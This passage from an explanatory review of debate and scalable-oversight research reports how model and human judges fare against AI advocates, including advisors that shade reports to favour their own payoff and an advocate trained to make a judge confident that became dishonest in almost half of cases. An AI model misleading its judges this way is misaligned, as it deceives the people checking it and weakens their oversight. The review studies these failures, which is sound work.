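| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 24.2% → 19.2% | 13.3% → 18.3% | 10.8% → 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 37.0% → 30.3% | 16.0% → 27.7% | 21.0% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 21.7% → 19.5% | 17.0% → 16.0% | 4.7% → 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 25.1% → 23.6% | 11.3% → 13.3% | 13.8% → 10.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 16.7% → 18.1% | 13.0% → 13.5% | 3.7% → 4.6% |

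Hearing the defence lowered accuracy below the answer-only level for one of the five judges, gpt-oss-20B. The loss of 1.4 points could be due to chance, given about 980 tasks. When Elasky and colleagues gave that judge shorter instructions, the defence instead raised its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, from 0.723 to 0.753. So the study contains no good evidence of net harm.

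The gains are also uncertain. On the puzzles, the defence corrected at least 12 of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on right solutions but made at least six of its verdicts on wrong solutions incorrect. For Claude Opus 4.5, it corrected at least 22 and made at least 14 incorrect. Splits this uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

Those gains also depended on how often the advocate was right. After reading the defence, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 70% of the wrong solutions, up from 40%, and rejected 4% of the right ones, down from 35%. If each judge's rates stayed fixed, the defence would stop helping Claude Opus 4.5 once about 51% of the solutions were wrong, and Gemini 3 Flash once about 55% were. The actual shares of wrong solutions were 39% and 38% respectively, so the advocates helped these judges mainly because they were right more often than not.

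Most of the errors every judge still made after the defence were acceptances of wrong solutions, including 96% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 92% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In four of the five pairings, judges accepted more wrong solutions with the defence than without it. Elasky and colleagues consider these errors worse for training than rejections of right solutions, because they reward flawed reasoning, whereas rejections only withhold a reward. By that standard, a defence can make verdicts more accurate but the training signal worse.

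Unlike the judges in the free-choice results of Kenton and colleagues, these judges could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones to some extent. After hearing the defence, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 99% of right solutions but only 49% of wrong ones. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because a judge can trace a program on an example or test a rule on a puzzle's training grids, and sometimes discover that a confident advocate is wrong.

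When Elasky and colleagues added a second advocate that solved the problem and defended its answer independently, the macro-F1 of the Qwen3-4B judge fell from 0.694 to 0.638. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the advocate, improved judging a great deal, but the defence then made little difference. The new judge scored 0.801 with the answer alone and 0.805 with the defence, as one would expect when judge and advocate share most of their knowledge and errors.

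Telling the judge to be suspicious had mixed effects. Under the original instructions, the judge had to treat the defence as biased and construct an independent check. Removing these and two other clauses raised Qwen3.5-35B's score with the defence from 0.692 to 0.774. In debate transcripts, Elasky and colleagues had found this judge inventing bugs in correct programs, apparently because the instructions pushed it to find a counterexample. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's score slightly, though some of the drop came from badly formatted verdicts.

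### People checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested human judges with an advocate that chose its own answer. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer, talked with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that GPT-3.5 answered exactly three correctly when asked directly.

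People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the conversation, which was still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. Half of the participants had also read prepared arguments for both answers before the conversation, and they finished at 73%. The other half, whose setup was closer to that of a lone advocate, finished at 69%.

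According to the published counts, people ended up right in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%) when the model's direct answer was wrong. The overall average implies that they were right about 82% of the time when it was right. If they would have scored 55% alone on both kinds of question, a wrong answer from the model lowered their accuracy by about 17 points and a right one raised it by about 27. The break-even dishonest share would then be about 60%, so even an advocate that was wrong half the time would have helped slightly.

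That probably overstates how well people can resist a determined advocate. In 20 of the 72 cases in which people overcame a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right one during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model that defended its wrong answer consistently would have given people fewer such openings. Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, as debate did for the model judges.

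**Web research.** In the second study, which gave people more time and better tools, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on the same subjects as the first study. Participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 again answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

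People who read the model's argument scored 74%, and those who also had the research questions scored 73%. A separate group of ten people, who did the web research without AI assistance, also scored 73%. Reading the argument therefore added about one point on average, but because the unaided group was so small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about nine.

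Scores varied much less among people who read only the model's argument, with a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 12 in the unaided group. Two of the ten unaided people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%, below nearly all of them. Advice that pulls everyone towards the advisor's own 75% would produce this pattern. It would help people who do worse than that alone and harm those who do better, and the average would show neither effect. The researchers did not assign the ten unaided people at random, though, so that group may simply have been more varied.

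Participants grew more confident in wrong answers as they did their research, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that people who verified any single claim in GPT-4's reasoning may have taken it as support for the conclusion. Confidence in wrong answers grew even in the second wave, which offered a bonus of $15 per correct answer. Another explanation is that the questions that mislead GPT-4 may also be ones where easily found web pages mislead people. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the unaided researchers also drifted towards the same wrong answers.

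In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, but the two studies did not support the hope this raised. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that on exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often than those who exchanged one or none. Recchia's team suspects that participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

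That strategy works because the errors are partly independent. A person who knows which of their answers to trust keeps the questions in *L* and gains those in *G*, without having to judge any arguments. Alternatively, people may simply have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. But if the researchers are right, this advantage will shrink as models come to know nearly everything their judges know. *L* then approaches zero, and so do the harm an honestly mistaken advocate can do and the judge's chance of catching its mistakes.

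### Advisors with a reason to mislead

All of these advocates gave wrong answers mainly because they did not know the right ones. An advocate that knows the right answer and gains from hiding it could give wrong answers far more often, specifically on the questions its judge would otherwise have got right. That would make *L* large even for a very capable model.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight language models in a simple game with such a conflict. The advisor sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it. The receiver wants to guess the number exactly, while the advisor earns most if the guess is too high by a fixed amount, called the bias. In Crawford and Sobel's standard economic theory of this game, the advisor reveals only a range that contains the number, because the receiver would not believe anything more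 precise. The ranges become fewer and wider as the bias grows, and with a bias of 0.12 there are only two.

The models simply reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

Nearly every one of these messages was false if read literally. Yet a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the number. Even a receiver who believes the message would be much better off than one with no advice. Without a message, the best guess is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of about 0.083. Believing a report that is always 0.12 too high gives a squared error of 0.0144.

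An advocate can't shade its answer in this way when a question has only two answers, so the benchmark does not translate directly into a dishonest share. It does help explain why a dishonest share of one half is so hard for a judge. If a judge knew that an advocate always chose the wrong answer, the judge could pick the other one and always be right. If the advocate is wrong exactly half the time, its choice tells the judge nothing, and only the arguments can help. For a judge who trusts the advocate regardless, the harm keeps growing as the dishonest share rises past one half.

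The benchmark offers only limited reassurance about how current models behave. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the theory calls for, the four reasoning models gave a correct range in between 20% and 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models almost never did. The more capable advisors could therefore produce the vaguer messages but did not do so unprompted. The researchers also point out that vagueness would not have helped the advisor. The advisor loses least by revealing everything to a receiver who learns how messages relate to the truth, so the game does not show what these models would do if they could gain by misleading the receiver.

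They also had no training in the game. The image experiment described earlier comes closer to training an advocate for it, because its advocate was rewarded only for making a frozen judge confident. On one set of images, the share of cases in which the advocate was dishonest rose to almost half, close to the even split that critics of assigned sides consider artificial.
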